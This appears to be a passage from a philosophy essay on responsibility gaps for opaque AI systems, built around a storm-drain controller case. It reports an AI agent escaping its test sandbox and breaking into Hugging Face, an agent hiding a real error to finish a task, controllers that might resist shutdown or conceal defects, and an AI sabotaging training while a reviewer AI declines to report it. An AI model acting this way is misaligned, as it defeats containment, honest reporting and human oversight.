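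### Choosing to run what one does not understand

Many people answer Matthias by looking for blame in an earlier decision. The operator could not have foreseen the accident, but somebody chose to run a system they did not understand, and that choice was within their control.

This is an argument from *culpable ignorance*, which is ignorance that is a person's own fault. In a 1983 article, the philosopher Holly Smith distinguished the *benighting act*, in which a person fails to learn something or makes it harder to learn, from the later act in which she does harm because she does not know it. At the water utility, the benighting act was the decision not to survey the mains. It was culpable if the managers had a reason to look, could have found out at a reasonable cost, and should have acted differently given what they would have found. The managers probably meet all three conditions, because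 old iron pipes corrode, surveys are affordable, and the utility could have lowered the pressure limit. The city does not meet the first, because nobody had any reason to investigate trapped air at low water.

The philosopher Gideon Rosen objects to this reasoning. If the utility's asset manager skipped the survey because it never occurred to him that he ought to order one, then blaming him requires showing that this ignorance was also his fault, and the same question can arise about whatever led to it. Rosen concludes that blame must trace back to a choice that someone knew was wrong, and that we can seldom be confident of finding one. His objection is serious when applied to private individuals but weaker for professionals, because anyone who accepts the job of looking after pipes has agreed to think about their condition.

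In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and that no person had directed each step. But OpenAI had told the system to attempt advanced attacks and had reduced its tendency to refuse. The containment was meant to keep those attacks away from real systems, so the kind of harm was foreseeable even though the flaw was not. Whether OpenAI deserves blame depends on how good the containment should have been.

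But people are not always blameworthy for running what they do not understand. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, because surgery without them was worse. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people can use an opaque system responsibly if they have good judgement and know enough about what it does. They accept that using it may be negligent when its unpredictability is likely to lead to dangers the users can foresee. They write mainly about soldiers, and they think no rulebook can capture good judgement, which would make it hard for a forum to check whether somebody had used it.

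The city's judgement is easier to check because the city has numbers. If it had refused the controller for being opaque, it would have expected three more deaths a decade. But the city also has to compare the controller with the best alternative, which may not be manual control. If a simple published rule for the gates would have cut deaths to 1.2 a decade, the opaque controller saves one further life every 50 years, and the council might reasonably prefer a rule its engineers can read. Matthias's lifts could run on fixed rules with somewhat longer waits, so they are hardly among the learning machines that he says society "cannot do without". Saving 9 percent on a building's energy bill also justifies much less risk than preventing floods does.

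The city can use this excuse only once, because after the cyclist's death it knows that air can build up when the water is low. If it leaves the controller unchanged and a second person dies the same way, the managers who made that decision meet both conditions for blame.

### Meaningful human control

Another reply is to design systems so that somebody stays responsible. One such approach, *meaningful human control*, began as a demand about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu trace the phrase to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36, and note that it still has no agreed definition and is not part of international humanitarian law.

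The most developed version comes from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who set two conditions in 2018. *Tracking* requires the whole arrangement of people, organisations and machines to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can and cannot do, know that others may rightly hold her accountable for it, and be able to fulfil that role. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action or predict each output. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that even a self-driving car without a supervisor could meet these conditions if it kept to a dedicated lane with readable signs.

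The tracing condition helps explain what went wrong at the water utility. The operator knew that people would hold her to account, but she did not know the system's limits. The developers understood the controller but not the pipes, and may never have considered themselves answerable for a burst main. Perhaps nobody met both halves of the condition. If so, the utility could have discovered this before the accident by asking who did.

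The city passes the tracing test if its chief drainage engineer understands the controller's limits and accepts her role. Tracking is harder to judge. The drains did not respond to the air pressure in the tunnel, which was certainly relevant that night. If tracking covers every relevant fact, any unforeseen accident shows a loss of control, and no real system passes. If it covers only facts that somebody could have known were relevant, the city had meaningful human control even though the cyclist died. The chief engineer would then be the right person to explain the death, but not to blame for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept this because they think some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable.

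### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) respond to Sparrow by proposing a contract. As a condition of holding a prestigious post, a senior officer or politician could agree beforehand to take the blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons do. The signatory would also get credit for anything the weapons did well. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It requires free and informed consent, and anyone who forces the signatory to agree becomes responsible instead. If no suitable person will sign, nobody should deploy the weapons.

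Champagne and Tonkens compare a person who agrees to take responsibility for an AI system to a ship's captain, who answers for the crew's conduct even when nobody can trace it to the captain's orders. They admit that their proposal uses the same mechanism as scapegoating, but argue that consent makes it fair.

Consent can transfer duties. If the city's drainage director had signed such an agreement, she would have to face the cyclist's family, explain the death and perhaps resign. It is much less clear that consent can transfer blame. A woman who agrees to serve her brother's prison sentence does not become guilty of his theft. The agreement therefore provides someone who must answer for the death and can be punished for it, but it does not close the culpability gap in the strict sense.

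The contract might still make deployments safer, because a director who risked her career would insist on thorough tests. But it could also attract overconfident people, and a company might pay somebody well to sign and shield everyone else from blame, making that person a moral crumple zone by contract. Champagne and Tonkens expect volunteers to become scarce after repeated disasters, but that would do little to prevent the first one. British financial regulators chose a milder arrangement, in which a named manager escapes punishment if she took reasonable steps. The drainage director would be cleared under that rule but punished for the same conduct under a blank cheque.

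### Whether the gap matters

Two philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps should cause much concern. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that responsibility takes several forms and that our practices are flexible enough to cover new technology. We can ask the city's engineers to explain the accident, apologise and change the system without first deciding that they are guilty. Peter Königs, in a 2022 article, asks pessimists to specify when such gaps arise and why they would be bad. He does not think that their consequences or the requirements of just war give a convincing reason to consider them bad.

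Tigard is right that much responsibility remains in the storm-drain case, but Matthias was asking about blame, and a gap in blame remains. Königs's challenge is harder to answer, because nobody at the city did anything wrong and so there is no bad conduct to deter. Punishing the engineers would mainly lead other cities to keep people operating the gates, and more residents would drown.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a similar position taken by Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller accept such responsibility gaps if the technology reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person low, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this could leave engineers to decide what counts as feasible, and that AI, unlike bridge building, does not yet have a settled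 standard of reasonable care. Families may also look for a scapegoat when no one is a proper target for their anger.

Ryan and colleagues report Munch's more positive view that a responsibility gap can be welcome because it spares individuals unfair blame. They reject leaving such gaps unexamined, partly because an operator may still take the blame and partly because nobody learns from an accident that goes unexamined.

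The strongest reason for concern is that careless companies can claim to be in the city's position. Suppose AI controllers cause 100 accidents. Ten are nobody's fault, and investigators find the culprit in half of the other 90. That leaves 55 accidents with no known culprit, though somebody was to blame for 45 of them. If the public accepts "responsibility gap" as an explanation, those 45 will look the same as the ten that were nobody's fault. A company that claims a responsibility gap should therefore have to show its surveys, tests and records, as the city could.

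### The older problem of many hands

The problem of many hands can also make an accident seem to be no one's fault. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in 1980, in writing about government officials. Ryan and colleagues note that he later applied it to the 2007 banking crisis and the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill.

Complete records would often solve this problem by showing who had done what. They would not help with the cyclist's death, because they would show that everyone acted sensibly. In another version of the story, a surveyor leaves out one tunnel, a tester skips one storm, a manager postpones a repair and an operator looks away for a minute. Each lapse is small, and the accident would not happen without all four. Here several people deserve a little blame, though it may seem far too little for a death.

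AI increases the number of people who contribute to an outcome. For a car, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list the driver, the manufacturer, the makers of its digital and machine-learning systems, other drivers whose data trained those systems, and the agencies that set standards, manage traffic and license drivers. Thompson proposed giving separate bodies a duty of oversight and assigning conflicting duties to different people, neither of which requires AI expertise. In the drainage system, this could mean that the manager who benefits from lower running costs does not also approve the safety tests.

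### The organisation as the responsible agent

If blame is spread too thinly among individuals, it may belong to the organisation. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that organisations can be agents in their own right, partly because a group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose a board of three will deploy a controller only if the tunnels are sound and the software is well tested.

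| Director | Tunnels sound? | Software well tested? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown | Yes | No | No |
| Costa | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the first two questions and follows its policy, it deploys the controller, although two of the three directors think it should not. After an accident, Brown and Costa can truthfully say they had doubts, and Ahmed may have had good reasons for both of his answers, yet the board as a body made the decision. A critic could reply that all three directors chose the voting procedure and could have noticed the conflict, so they may still be individually accountable.

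An organisation can also have knowledge that no single member has. Suppose a maintenance worker had reported air hissing from a manhole on a dry day, and an engineer knew that the controller was trying new gate sequences. Neither could have foreseen the accident alone, but the city could have if someone had put the two reports together, and it might be culpable for failing to do so. In the original case no such reports existed, and the city had no more reason than its engineers to expect the accident. Treating the city as the responsible agent gives the family an organisation to question and seek compensation from, but it still does not make anyone culpable.

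Punishing organisations is also difficult. Champagne and Tonkens observe that a fine works on a company only because it hurts people such as shareholders. If the city were fined, its taxpayers would pay, including the cyclist's family. DeBardeleben adds that organisational liability has to affect the system before anything goes wrong, through limits on what the AI may do and records of what it did.

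### Could the controller itself be accountable?

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls the problem *accountability asymmetry*. A human operator knows that she may lose her job over a bad decision, and this can influence her before she acts. When an AI system does harm, the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. They can repair the system by retraining it or switch it off, but the prospect of either could not have deterred it.

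Better foresight would not give an AI agent a personal stake in the results of its actions. In one of DeBardeleben's examples, an agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It may correctly predict that loosening a numerical tolerance will hide a real error, and do it anyway because its task is to make the run finish. Developers can penalise such choices in training, which may improve the agent's behaviour but does not give it a personal stake either.

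Someone might build a controller that cares about its own survival, so that threats could deter it. DeBardeleben warns that such a system might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. The drain controller would then have a reason to hide a near miss from which the city could have learned about trapped air. Sparrow's requirement would also be hard to meet, because the machine would have to suffer in a way that moved us. If we then punished it by mistake, we would owe it compensation.

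Another AI might not be a reliable judge of the operating AI's conduct. DeBardeleben describes simulated experiments by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI reviewer declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. A reviewer with different information and no part in the task would be a better check, though it would probably have missed the trapped air as well.

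Making machines legal persons could help their owners avoid responsibility. A 2017 resolution of the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for robots, and critics including the computer scientist Joanna Bryson warned that companies could use it to avoid liability. Suppose the provider makes the drain controller a legal person with €50,000, and a court awards the cyclist's family €1 million. The family collects €50,000, while the provider keeps its profits and installs a new controller with its own funds. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring insurance for the full amount, but the city or the provider could buy the same insurance without making the controller a person.
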